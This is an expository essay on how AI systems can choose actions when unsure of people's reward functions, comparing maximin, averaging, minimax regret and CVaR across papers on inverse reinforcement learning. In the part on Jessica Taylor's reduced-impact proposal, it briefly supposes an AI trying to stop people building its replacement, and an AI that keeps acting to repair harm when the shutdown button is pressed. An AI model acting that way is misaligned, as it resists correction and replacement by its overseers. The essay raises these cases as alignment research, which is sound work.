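Acting for the worst case often sacrifices some performance. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) describes the general complaint that worst-case methods can be so cautious that they do poorly when conditions turn out milder. Lazzati and Metelli likewise call the worst-case approach potentially too conservative. In the unseen terrain example, an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar gives up whatever is good there, and it is just as cautious when danger is unlikely.

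Minimising worst-case regret is the usual remedy, because it also counts missed opportunities. In the two-route example, the expert's route has a regret of 0 or 20, depending on which reward function is correct, and the other route has a regret of 10 or 0. An agent that can randomise minimises its worst-case expected regret by taking the other route two-thirds of the time, which keeps that regret below 7 under both reward functions. Plain maximin always takes the other route, so its regret can be as high as 10.

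Worst-case regret is harder to compute than worst-case utility, though. A fixed policy's utility is linear in the reward weights, so finding the weights that minimise it is easy. Regret compares the policy with the best policy for those weights, which changes as the weights change. Finding the weights that maximise regret therefore means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general. The 2024 paper notes that robust regret minimisation is strongly NP-hard (roughly, no efficient algorithm is likely to exist) when each uncertain coefficient in the objective can vary independently within its own range.

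### Measuring from the status quo

Maximin alone does not keep a system's impact small. If one reward function in the set gives the present state of the world a very low score, a maximin agent will try to change the world to raise that score. In *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai*, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a version meant to prevent this. She shifts every utility function in the set so that it gives 0 to the status quo, which she defines as what the AI expects to happen if it shuts down immediately. The AI then maximises the lowest expected utility across the set. Since shutting down guarantees 0, it will act only if the expected utility of acting is at least 0 under every function.

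An observer who doesn't know how a person plans is left with a set that contains both a utility function and its reverse. Anything that helps one harms the other, so the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down. Taylor accepts this outcome because the AI at least makes nothing worse in expectation.

Whether an action raises a utility function in expectation depends on what the AI knows. An AI that knows too little about which situation it is in might raise one utility function in some situations and another in others. Each would then rise on average, even though one would fall in the situation people actually face. Taylor therefore wants the AI to have all the information that people have, though she doubts that anyone could write it all down. The AI would also have to predict the status quo, including how likely people are to build a safe AI later.

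She also tried to combine maximin with learning. Suppose a host doesn't know whether a guest prefers tea or coffee. The guest's favourite is worth 5, the other drink 0, and water 3 in either case. With no further information, a host using maximin serves water. Now suppose the host will get a hint that is right 75% of the time, whichever drink the guest prefers. Following the hint is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 on average in either case, which is more than water, so the host follows it without having to estimate how likely the guest is to prefer tea.

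But this conflicts with the earlier requirement that the AI have nearly all the information people have, because it may then learn nothing new about the utility function from later hints. Taylor saw no clear way to fix this without weakening the safety guarantee.

Another variant adds a small weight on some main goal, so that the AI pursues it as long as the other utility functions don't lose much. The hope is that when someone presses the shutdown button, the AI will take this as evidence against the main goal and become more conservative. Taylor points out that instead of simply shutting down, the AI might start working to repair any harm it had already done to the other utility functions, which could be quite dangerous.

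### Two objections to Taylor's proposal

One reader raised two objections in the comments, and Taylor replied to both. The first supposes that one utility function in the set is wrong, and that the AI predicts people will notice and build a new AI without that function. The AI might then try to stop them, or to get the wrong function into the new AI. Taylor answered that the status quo already includes people building the new AI. Stopping them would push the value of the utility functions that the new AI serves below 0, so the maximin agent wouldn't do it.

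This works only if the later AI's utility function is in the original set, as she acknowledged. The exception is important because people may well want to replace the AI when they find that its set is missing something they care about, and in that case the rule does not protect the replacement.

The second objection is that one utility function might score far below the others and take up all the AI's attention. Taylor replied that setting every function to 0 at the status quo mostly prevents this, but that one function could still be much harder to raise, and the AI would then put more resources into it.

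Acting for the worst case can direct most of an AI's effort to the utility function that is hardest to raise. Suppose two utility functions start at 0, and an AI has 11 hours to spend. Each hour raises the first by 10 or the second by 1. Maximin spends 1 hour on the first and 10 on the second, which brings both to 10. An even split would bring them to 55 and 5.5. If the second function is a mistake, 10 of the 11 hours are wasted. If the AI can't raise the second function, the minimum stays at 0 however much it raises the first, so maximin gives it no reason to raise the first.

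The commenter suggested a rule that starts closer to adding up the utility functions and approaches maximin as the AI's resources grow. Another option discussed was a soft minimum, which gives the lowest function the most weight but still counts the others. Either would make the AI spend more time where it can do more good, but neither would stop it from spending some of its time on a wrong function.

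### Worst-case reasoning about the world

Taylor describes her AI as having *Knightian uncertainty* about the utility function, meaning it has a list of possible utility functions but no probabilities for them. Researchers have developed this idea most fully for uncertainty about the world. Vanessa Kosoy developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alex Appel. She described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a mathematical framework for non-realizability, the problem that the real environment may not match any hypothesis an agent can consider.

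An infra-Bayesian agent averages over the possibilities it has probabilities for and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose the commuter doesn't know her chance of making the connection, only that it lies between 50% and 90%. If she treats every value in that range as equally likely, changing trains is worth −46.1, better than the direct train's −50. If she assumes the worst, changing is worth −51.5, and she takes the direct train. So she may have chosen the direct train without hating missed connections or skipping the calculation. An observer who assumed that she averages would infer that missed connections upset her.

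*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. The agent handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and sets the prizes before the agent chooses. In both tests, the agent was uncertain about how the world would respond, but not about which outcomes were valuable.

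In theory, worst-case reasoning extends easily to values, since an agent can treat the person's reward function as another unknown fact about its environment. This is worth trying because probabilities over reward functions are hard to justify. The usual preference for simple hypotheses doesn't give sensible probabilities when the planner is unknown.

Learning what people want can help such an agent, despite the worry that it would assume the worst whatever it learned. The host's hint raised the guaranteed utility from 3 to 3.75, but only because a tea lover and a coffee lover would give different hints. A reversed reward function with a reversed planner predicts exactly the same behaviour as the original pair, so watching the person can't raise the guarantee.

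Uncertainty about values can be harder to resolve than uncertainty about the world. An agent that is pessimistic about train connections can ride the trains and find out, but an agent that is pessimistic about people's values may remain so unless people supply assumptions about how they choose. Worst-case reasoning about values also needs a common scale to compare scores from different utility functions, whereas worst-case reasoning about the world uses only one utility function.

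Aryal and colleagues' framework lets an agent nest averaging and worst-case reasoning, so it doesn't have to be pessimistic about every question of value. Suppose the host knows that 70% of guests prefer tea, which makes tea worth 3.5 on average, compared with 3 for water. But the caffeine might keep the guest awake, which would reduce tea's value by 0.8, and the host has no idea how likely that is. Averaging over tastes and assuming the worst about sleep makes tea worth 2.7, so the host serves water. If the host knew that the chance of a bad night was 50%, tea would be worth 3.1 and the host would serve it.

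## What happens if it averages over the set?

To average over reward functions, a system needs a weight for each one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed getting the weights from Bayes' theorem. The observer starts with a *prior*, the weighting she assumes before she sees any behaviour. She multiplies the weight of each reward function by its *likelihood*, the probability that someone with those rewards would have acted as this person did. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the *posterior*:

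P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir use the softmax model for the likelihood, so a choice that is unlikely under a reward function lowers that function's weight without ruling it out.

Suppose the observer thinks the commuter is equally likely to care only about minutes or to hate a missed connection as much as 40 extra minutes. With β = 0.1, she would take the direct train on 34% of mornings in the first case and 51% in the second. After five direct trains in a row, the observer's probability that she hates missed connections rises from 50% to 89%.

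Observing more mornings would eventually settle this question. But everything the translator does has the same likelihood under the library reward as under the walking reward, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value.

### Planning with the mean

A system with these weights could look for the policy with the lowest average regret. This sounds hard, because regret compares each policy with the best one for each reward function. But the comparison drops out. If w(R) is the weight of R and best(R) is the utility of the best policy for R, the average regret of a policy π is

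Σ w(R) [best(R) − U(π, R)] = Σ w(R) best(R) − Σ w(R) U(π, R)

The term with best(R) is the same whichever policy the system follows. Minimising average regret is therefore the same as maximising average utility. A policy's utility is also linear in the rewards, since it adds up each reward times the discounted time spent earning it. So

Σ w(R) U(π, R) = U(π, R̄), where R̄ = Σ w(R) R

The system only has to compute the mean reward function R̄ and plan with it as if it were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on this result. Lazzati and Metelli show that it still holds when the system acts in a new environment or has to stay within a budget. Planning for worst-case regret can't be simplified in this way.

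The mean depends on how much is at stake as well as on what is likely. Suppose a helper has to choose the commuter's train after those five mornings. On average, changing trains is worth −49.8 and the direct train −50, so the helper chooses the route with a change, although it is 89% sure that she would prefer the direct train. If she hates missed connections, changing is worse for her by only 0.6, but if she cares only about minutes, the direct train is worse by 6.6. If she takes the direct train on a sixth morning, the direct train then has the higher average.

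A helper that acted on the single most probable reward function would have chosen the direct train straight away. Ramachandran and Amir show that, when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to picking the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero. They prefer the mean reward function because the posterior usually has several peaks, and the highest one may not be typical of the rest.

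### Computing the mean by sampling

With more than a few candidates, nobody can weigh every reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through them. It starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. If a change raises the posterior probability, the program accepts it. If a change lowers the probability, the program accepts it with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old. In the long run, it visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the functions it visits approaches the posterior mean.

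The likelihood depends on the best policy for each proposed reward function, and finding that policy is the slow part. PolicyWalk keeps the best policy for the current reward function and corrects it only when a change to the reward function makes some other action better. The correction usually takes a few steps.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only with the square of the number of states, N. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They say this is no real restriction because the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards. But in the softmax model, smaller rewards mean more random choices, so for large N the guarantee covers only people who choose almost at random.

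The method did well on simulated agents in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. Some agents had not quite finished learning to act well, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method inferred rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the resulting policies lost less value. The tests used a uniform prior, which was slightly wrong because the true rewards followed a bell curve.

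Random walks become too slow when there are many rewards to infer. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid them by fitting an approximate distribution over the Q-values. Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem, but going the other way takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over the next action a′

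Their method is the first Bayesian one to learn from raw pixels, including in two Atari games. The full distribution over reward functions also lets a system choose a risk-averse policy, which it can't do from the mean alone. Bajgar and colleagues note that large practical applications, such as Google Maps, generally still fit a single reward function.

The weights can come from a prior on how close to optimal the person is, instead of from softmax. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) takes this approach, and calls softmax awkward and hard to justify. Each reward function's weight then depends on how far the person's behaviour would fall short of optimal under it. This is a gradual version of the strict limits that Kim and colleagues later placed on their demonstrators.

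### A prior that only looks neutral

The prior can contain knowledge about a task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one prior for tasks where most states hardly matter and another for those where a few goals have large rewards. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, since whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure.

Lazzati and Metelli ask what to do without any such knowledge. Giving every reward function in the feasible set the same weight doesn't work, because the set is unbounded, so the average doesn't exist. The usual solution is to limit each reward to between −1 and 1 and treat all combinations as equally likely. The possible reward functions then form a cube with one dimension for each reward. This favours some policies over others, even though it looks neutral.

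Here is their example, retold with a student who is either at home or in the library. At home he can stay or walk to the library. Once in the library he never leaves, but each hour he picks the window desk or the door desk. He takes the walk at most once and his discount factor is close to 1, so the reward for the walk hardly matters.

| What he does at home | Desk he picks in the library | Optimal when | Share of the cube |
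|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Window | home beats window, window beats door | 1/6 |
| Stays | Door | home beats door, door beats window | 1/6 |
| Walks to the library | Window | window beats both | 1/3 |
| Walks to the library | Door | door beats both | 1/3 |

Before seeing him do anything, an observer with this prior is two-thirds sure that he will go to the library. The only reason is that the library has two desks and home has one place to sit. With nine desks, she would be 90% sure.

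Whether this is a fault depends on what the observer should expect. An observer could reasonably think that a place with more options is more likely to contain the best one. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that, for people who choose optimally, the favouritism averages out over randomly chosen transition probabilities. But they want every policy to be equally likely in the environment where the observer watches, and the cube doesn't provide that.

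### The corrected prior and its means

Their correction limits the state values V and the penalties ζ, rather than the rewards V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a) themselves, and gives all combinations within those limits the same weight. For optimal choice, it also adjusts the range of V to the policy so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share.

The range of V is centred on zero, so V averages to zero in every state. The two terms containing V therefore drop out of the mean, leaving minus the average penalty. Under optimal choice, the average penalty is zero for the actions the person takes and the same positive number for all the others. Rescaling and shifting the mean gives 1 for the actions taken and 0 for the rest. Under the noisy models, the choice frequencies determine the penalties and therefore the mean.

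| Behaviour model | Mean reward of action a in state s | Tea, coffee, water |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | 1 if she takes a, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0 (if she only ever drinks tea) |
| Maximum causal entropy | ln π(a given s) | −0.51, −1.20, −2.30 |
| Softmax | ln( π(a given s) / probability of her likeliest action in s ) | 0, −0.69, −1.79 |

These formulas apply to states the person visits. Under optimal choice, every action in an unvisited state gets 1/k, where k is the number of actions, because any of them could be the one she would take. The formulas for the noisy models assume that she visits every state.

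An observer who uses these formulas doesn't need sampling, or even the transition probabilities. If the person chooses optimally, she only has to see them once in each state they visit. If there are 10 such states, and each recording has at least a 10% chance of including any given state, 53 recordings give exactly the right mean with 95% probability.

The correction has a drawback, though. Suppose the student stays at home, and on days that begin in the library he takes the window desk. Averaging over the cube gives 0.5 for being at home, 0 for the window desk and −0.5 for the door desk. Averaging with the corrected prior gives 1 for both home and the window desk, so a helper that could put him in either place would have no reason to choose one over the other. In the cube the walk can't be worse than −1, so a student who stays at home for good must like home at least as much as the library.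 The corrected prior allows for a walk so unpleasant that he stays at home although he would rather be in the library.

The corrected prior is also neutral only in the environment where the observer watched the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favour some policies over others in a new environment, which is where a system would use it.

### Averaging rewards replaying her actions

All three formulas give the highest reward in each state to whatever the person does most often there. For the translator, the optimal-choice mean is 1 for going to the library and for staying there, and 0 for her other two actions. This matches her library reward, but the mean would have been the same if she had only liked the walk, because it rewards her usual action in each state wherever that action leads.

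Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the person has visited every state and there are no extra constraints, the best policy under the optimal-choice mean is to do what she did in every state, whatever the new transition probabilities and discount factor. Under the softmax mean, the best policy is to do what she did most often in each state. The result doesn't cover maximum causal entropy, where the mean also depends on how decisive she is. For example, the mean is −0.69 for either train at an interchange with two equally good onward trains, but 0 at an interchange with only one, so a system using this mean in a new environment may avoid places where she had a choice.

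So a system that infers rewards in this way, and then plans with them, ends up copying, which inferring rewards was meant to avoid.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a 10 by 10 grid. The person can move left, right, up or down, or stay put. In one simulation she moves right for a few steps and then stops. The system has to act in a second grid where the directions are reversed, so the "right" action moves it left. The policy it finds is very similar to one designed to match how often the person took each action in each square.

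They also tried copying the person's actions where she had shown them and acting at random elsewhere, which could produce quite meaningless behaviour. Planning with an arbitrary utility function from the feasible set produced behaviour that had little to do with hers. Averaging looks sensible next to these, but the test measured how the system's behaviour compared with hers, not whether she got what she wanted.

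Replaying her actions can take the system away from the square where she stopped, even if she wanted to reach that square. Suppose she went right three times and then stayed. In the reversed grid, the system starts one square short of her final square. Pressing "left" takes it there but earns nothing, and it can then earn 1 per step by staying. With a discount factor of 0.95, it moves to her square and stays. With a discount factor of 0.7, it presses "right" and moves away, because the rewards for pressing "right" are worth 2.8, while reaching her square is worth only 2.3.

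More evidence from the person can make the result worse. Suppose she shows that, from every square in the row, she would press "right" until she reached the last one and then stay. The system now presses "right" from every other square, whatever its discount factor, and ends up at the opposite end of the row.

Replaying would be correct if she cared about which button she pressed, as someone practising the piano might. It is probably wrong here, because most people crossing a grid want to get somewhere. The corrected prior can't encode this expectation, because a wish to be in a particular place shows up in V, which the averaging cancels.

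Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already warned about the maximum causal entropy formula. They called the logarithm of the action probability a "heavily entangled" reward because it scores each action by what was best in the original environment. In several of their experiments, this reward only encouraged the system to mimic the expert, and it failed when the environment changed. To fix this, they assumed that the reward depends only on the state. If that is true and the original environment meets a technical condition, the inferred reward gives the right optimal policy under any transition probabilities.

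*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the condition for discount factors close to 1. Roughly, the only way to score the states so that the expected score never changes from one step to the next must be to give them all the same score.

Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge the warning. They defend the formula only as the choice with the lowest average error when the observer can't assume anything more, and they describe their prior as a mathematical tool, not a belief about people. That defence is sound but rarely applies to people, because an observer who watches someone cross a room already knows a good deal about why people cross rooms. If she relies on a prior that leaves this out, she will do worse than if she used her own judgement. The assumption that only the state matters can also be wrong, for example for a translator who loves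 the walk.

### Acting on a mean that matches nobody

One objection to averaging is that the mean utility function may not match any candidate in the set. If half the candidates assign the highest utility to one outcome and half to another, the system may choose a third.

The mean reward function is also in the feasible set for the environment where the observer watched, because mixing members of a cone or a plane gives another member. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the behaviour model is right, the best policy under their mean is also optimal in that environment under the person's true rewards.

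The objection applies in new environments and when the observer has only a few candidates. Suppose the host's guest values either tea or coffee at 5, the other drink at 0, and water at 3. If both kinds of guest are equally likely, tea and coffee each average 2.5 and water averages 3, so the host serves water, although neither kind of guest likes it best. But water is always worth 2 less than the guest's favourite, while guessing between tea and coffee loses 2.5 on average. Either kind of guest would also prefer water to a coin toss between tea and coffee.

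If every candidate reward function ranks policy A above policy B, the mean does too, because an average of positive differences is positive. So a system that averages may choose a policy that no candidate ranks first, but it will never choose one that every candidate ranks below the same available alternative.

The system must average the reward functions, not the positions of their goals. Suppose a pilot wants to land on a pad that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mean reward function has two pads, each worth half as much, and the system lands on one of them. If the designer averages the two positions instead, the craft lands in the middle, where there is no pad.

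Maximising the mean is therefore the best choice under the stated weights, assuming that the candidates' scores share a common scale. The argument doesn't determine the weights. If the observer doesn't know how the person plans, every reward function fits her behaviour as well as its exact opposite does. With equal weights the two cancel, so the mean is zero everywhere and all policies tie. If the two get weights of 51% and 49%, the mean is 0.02 times the first reward function. That scaling doesn't change which policy is best, so the system acts as if the first were certainly correct.

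## When do the two rules disagree, and what decides the answer?

If one policy is best under every candidate reward function, it is also a best choice under both maximin and averaging. The two rules can disagree only when no single policy is best under all the candidates. The policy each rule picks then often depends on things that behaviour can't reveal, such as where a reward function has its zero.

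Huang and colleagues' two routes are a convenient test of the two rules. The expert's route is worth 100 under one reward function, A, and 70 under the other, B. The alternative route is worth 90 under both.

### How large a mistake could the expert be making?

Suppose the set can also contain mixtures of A and B, and let p be the share of B in a mixture. The expert's route is then worth 100 − 30p, and the other route is still worth 90. When p is above 1/3, the expert's route is the worse one, and she loses 30p − 10 by taking it. An observer who assumes that she loses at most ε keeps the mixtures with

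30p − 10 ≤ ε, or p ≤ (10 + ε)/30

The expert's route does worst at the largest p that fits, where it is worth 90 − ε. Since the other route is worth 90, maximin leaves the expert's route for any ε above 0. If all the mixtures that fit have equal weight, the average p is half the largest one, so the expert's route is worth on average

100 − 30 × (10 + ε)/60 = 95 − ε/2

This is more than 90 as long as ε is below 10.

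| ε | Mixtures that fit | Expert's route, worst case | Expert's route, average | Maximin takes | Averaging takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p up to 1/3 | 90 | 95 | either route | expert's route |
| 1 | p up to 11/30 | 89 | 94.5 | other route | expert's route |
| 5 | p up to 1/2 | 85 | 92.5 | other route | expert's route |
| 10 | p up to 2/3 | 80 | 90 | other route | either route |
| 20 or more | all | 70 | 85 | other route | other route |

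With ε at 1, maximin gives up a gain of as much as 10 to avoid a loss of at most 1. It switches to the other route so early because that route has a fixed value, and the expert's route is worth less than that exactly when she is making a mistake. So in this example maximin switches if the expert could be wrong at all, while averaging takes into account how wrong she could be.

The result of averaging also depends on the mixtures' weights. If each mixture's weight is proportional to its p, the average p is two-thirds of the largest p, and averaging no longer selects the expert's route once ε exceeds 5, instead of 10.

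### Moving the zero and changing the scale

Suppose that only A and B are possible and each has a weight of one half. Both rules select the other route, which is worth 90 both in the worst case and on average. The expert's route is worth 70 in the worst case and 85 on average. The table shows the results of two changes to these numbers.

| | Expert's route under A and B | Other route under A and B | Maximin takes | Averaging takes |
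|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 100 and 70 | 90 and 90 | other route (90 against 70) | other route (90 against 85) |
| 40 subtracted from A | 60 and 70 | 50 and 90 | expert's route (60 against 50) | other route (70 against 65) |
| B divided by 10 | 100 and 7 | 90 and 9 | other route (9 against 7) | expert's route (53.5 against 49.5) |

Subtracting 40 from every value under A doesn't change which route scores higher under A, or by how much. Both averages fall by 20, so averaging picks the same route as before. But both routes now have their lowest value under A, so the worst-case rule picks the expert's route, which scores higher under A.

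Dividing B by 10 doesn't change which route B favours either, but it reduces the difference between the routes from 20 to 2. The difference under A is 10, so the average now favours A's preferred route. Maximin still chooses B's preferred route, because both routes get their lowest values under B.

An expert who chooses optimally would act the same way after either change. If she follows the softmax model with a known β, her choices reveal the scale of her rewards, so the second change can't affect averaging. Her choices still don't reveal the zero point of her rewards, so maximin needs an extra assumption under all three standard behaviour models.

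Economists met the same problem when they tried to combine several people's utility functions into one ranking of options. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved which methods are possible, and we can apply their results by replacing the people with candidate reward functions. They require that:

- the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities of those two
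- an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher
- it makes no difference which person has which utility function

If the method must also ignore where each utility function has its zero, but can use a common scale, it has to add up the utilities. A version of maximin that breaks ties by the next-lowest utility also meets the three requirements, but it has to compare levels of utility across people.

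If neither the zeros nor the scales are comparable, the first two requirements leave only dictatorship, in which the ranking follows only one person's preferences. An observer would then have to pick one reward function from the set, as many early methods did. A compromise between maximin and averaging therefore has to drop one of the requirements, or get a zero or a scale from somewhere other than behaviour.

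### A reward function and its reverse

An observer who doesn't know how a person plans may be unable to tell whether the person's reward function is R or its negative, −R. If the observer gives the two equal weight, all policies tie under averaging.

Maximin usually does pick a policy. The worst case for a policy with utility U is the lower of U and −U, so maximin picks the policy whose utility is closest to zero. If R is A, the expert's route is worth 100 and the other route is worth 90, so maximin picks the other route. If we subtract 100 from A before reversing it, the routes are worth 0 and −10, and maximin picks the expert's route. In both cases the observer has learned nothing about what the person wants, and the choice depends entirely on where we set zero, which is arbitrary.

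### Minimax regret

One way to remove the zero is to minimise worst-case regret instead of maximising worst-case utility. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use this rule, known as *minimax regret*:

min over π of [ max over R in F of ( best(R) − U(π, R) ) ]

Here best(R) is again the utility of the best policy under R. The expression in square brackets is the policy's maximum regret, which also gives a guarantee. If it is 10, no other policy could have beaten this one by more than 10, whichever reward function in the set is right.

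The expert's route has a regret of 0 under A and 20 under B, and the other route has 10 and 0, so an agent that minimises its maximum regret and can't randomise takes the other route. Subtracting 40 from A changes none of these regrets. With the mixtures, the maximum regret is ε (up to 20) for the expert's route and 10 for the other, so the agent switches when ε passes 10, as it does under averaging. But minimax regret still needs a common scale, because dividing B by 10 cuts the regret of 20 to 2 and the agent goes back to the expert's route.

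Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why ignoring the zero is useful. Suppose a government is planning power stations and doesn't know whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. If they do, building a hydrogen network would cost a lot whichever power stations it chose. A planner who minimises the worst total cost might therefore choose power stations based only on the hydrogen scenario, even if the choice hardly matters there. Minimax regret avoids this by leaving out costs that are the same for every option.

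They also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where each cost was a random number between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost gave 0.325, the best possible here because the scenarios were equally likely. Minimax regret came close to that result without using any probabilities.

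Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret to decide what to ask a person about her rewards. Their program asked whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state was above some number. It concentrated on rewards that mattered to its current policy or to the policy that would beat that policy by the most. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the program needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy it could prove optimal. About two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy.

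Maximin policies had much higher regret under the true rewards. After the first few questions, they even had lower worst-case utilities than the minimax regret policies, although maximin maximises worst-case utility. This happened because each program used its own rule to choose questions, and minimax regret led to better ones. In a larger test, which divided computing resources between two servers, the questions covered 12% of the rewards under minimax regret and 68% under maximin.

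### When an unused option changes the choice

Minimax regret does not need a zero because it lets the comparison between two options depend on which other options are available. Suppose a third route opens that is worth 115 under A and 10 under B.

| | Regret under A | Regret under B | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Other route | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| New route | 0 | 80 | 80 |

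The agent now takes the expert's route, although it took the other route before and neither has changed. Allowing it to randomise doesn't help much, because its chance of taking the expert's route still rises from 1/3 to 5/6, even though it never takes the new route.

Anderson and Zachary point out that firms competing for a contract could exploit this by proposing a project they don't expect to win. The problem is limited, because an option that isn't the best in any scenario can't change the choice unless the agent picks it. Anderson and Zachary add that comparing options two at a time under the rule can produce a cycle, with the first preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

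Not everyone thinks this is a serious fault. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) traces the objection to Herman Chernoff in 1954 and cites Amartya Sen's reply that we can't soundly judge a rule by an axiom alone, because the context of the decision matters. It defends minimax regret partly because a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) accepts that the objection is well known and gives axioms for a dynamically consistent version of the rule.

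The defence seems reasonable when the list of options is fixed. It is weaker for a system that keeps discovering new options, because each discovery might change its choice among the old ones.

Anderson and Zachary have another objection, which applies to maximin too. If a planner has to set n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 of the scenarios determine the minimax choice. A planner who uses the rule to avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities therefore relies on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

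### Averaging over the worst few per cent

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, look for a compromise that uses probabilities. In their examples, a car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road should treat it as dangerous, but a robot vacuum cleaner that detects an unfamiliar pattern on the carpet can probably carry on.

Their method uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average utility of a policy over the worst part of the weighted set. If α is 0.95, that means the worst 5%. For a list of reward functions with weights, the formula is

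CVaR(π) = max over σ of { σ − E[ max(0, σ − U(π, R)) ] / (1 − α) }

Here E is the weighted average over reward functions, and the best σ is the utility at the edge of the worst 5%. The agent then maximises a mixture of CVaR and the ordinary average:

λ × E[U(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR(π)

This is averaging when λ is 1, and it approaches maximin over the reward functions with nonzero weight when λ is 0 and α is close to 1.

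For the mixtures of A and B with ε at 5, the expert's route is equally likely to be worth anything from 85 to 100, so its average is 92.5 and its CVaR at α = 0.95 is about 85.4. An agent keeps the expert's route if λ is above about 0.65 and takes the other route if λ is below that.

The method is fast because it can search over randomised policies with linear programming. In one test, a factory machine becomes more expensive to neglect as it ages. Neglect usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α at 0.99, the policy that maximised average utility never replaced the machine's parts. With λ at 0, the agent always replaced them in the last of the four stages of ageing and sometimes in the two before it. Policies with intermediate values of λ had slightly lower average utility but did much better in the worst 1% of cases.

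CVaR compares levels of utility, so it needs a zero. Brown and colleagues offer two versions. One uses each policy's utility as it stands, and the other first subtracts the demonstrator's utility under the same reward function. The second version is unaffected by where each candidate reward function has its zero, but it favours the demonstrator's behaviour by making it the safe choice.

When A and B have equal weights and α is 0.95, the agent in the first version chooses the other route over the expert's at every value of λ. In the second version, the expert's route always scores 0, while the other route scores −10 under A and +20 under B, so the agent takes the expert's route unless λ exceeds 2/3.

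The two versions also disagreed in a grid of white and red squares. A demonstrator had kept to the white squares on her way to the exit, and the agent had to choose a route in a corner she never visited. With λ at 0, the version without a baseline took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might be costly too and the longer route had more of them. The version with the baseline avoided red squares, because high costs for white squares would have hurt the demonstrator as well and so affected its choice less.

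Both versions did better than a maximum entropy method and an earlier maximin method, on average and in the worst 5%. But Brown and colleagues judged every method on the inferred distribution over reward functions that their own method was designed to do well on, so the test doesn't show what would happen if that distribution were wrong.

The worst few per cent of cases, which CVaR averages, often come from the prior. Suppose the agent meets a terrain that no demonstrator has crossed. If the prior treats all rewards from −1 to 1 as equally likely, the CVaR for one step there is −0.95. With a bell curve of the same average and spread, it is −1.19. The average reward is 0 either way, and the observed behaviour gives no reason to prefer either prior.

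Anderson and Zachary describe a related compromise for someone who knows a little about the probabilities. The planner lists every set of weights w that seems acceptable, and prepares for the worst of them:

max over π of [ min over acceptable w of Σ w(R) U(π, R) ]

If the observer knows only that A is at least as likely as B, the expert's route is worth at least 85 on average, and she should take the other route. If she knows that A is at least three times as likely as B, the expert's route is worth at least 92.5, and she should take that route. CVaR is a special case in which a set of weights is acceptable if no weight is more than 1/(1 − α) times its original value, or 20 times when α is 0.95. All rules of this kind need a common zero and a common scale, unless only one set of weights is acceptable.

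### Inverse reward design and its zero point

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), tackled the choice of a zero directly. In their set-up, a designer writes a proxy reward for a robot after thinking about one training environment. The robot treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The probability that she would write a given proxy if her true reward function were R is

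P(proxy | R) ∝ exp( β × utility under R of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training )

In their example, the designer thinks about grass, dirt and a target, but forgets about lava. Since the training environment contains no lava, reward functions that penalise it fit the proxy just as well as those that don't. The robot draws a sample of reward functions that fit and chooses the path ξ with the best worst case:

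max over ξ of [ min over sampled R of U(ξ, R) ]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that planning for the worst case can fail badly. The rewards depend on measured features, and the zero of a measurement is usually arbitrary. Moving these zeros in the training environment doesn't change which reward functions the robot infers, or what it chooses if it averages over them, but it can completely change what it chooses if it plans for the worst case.

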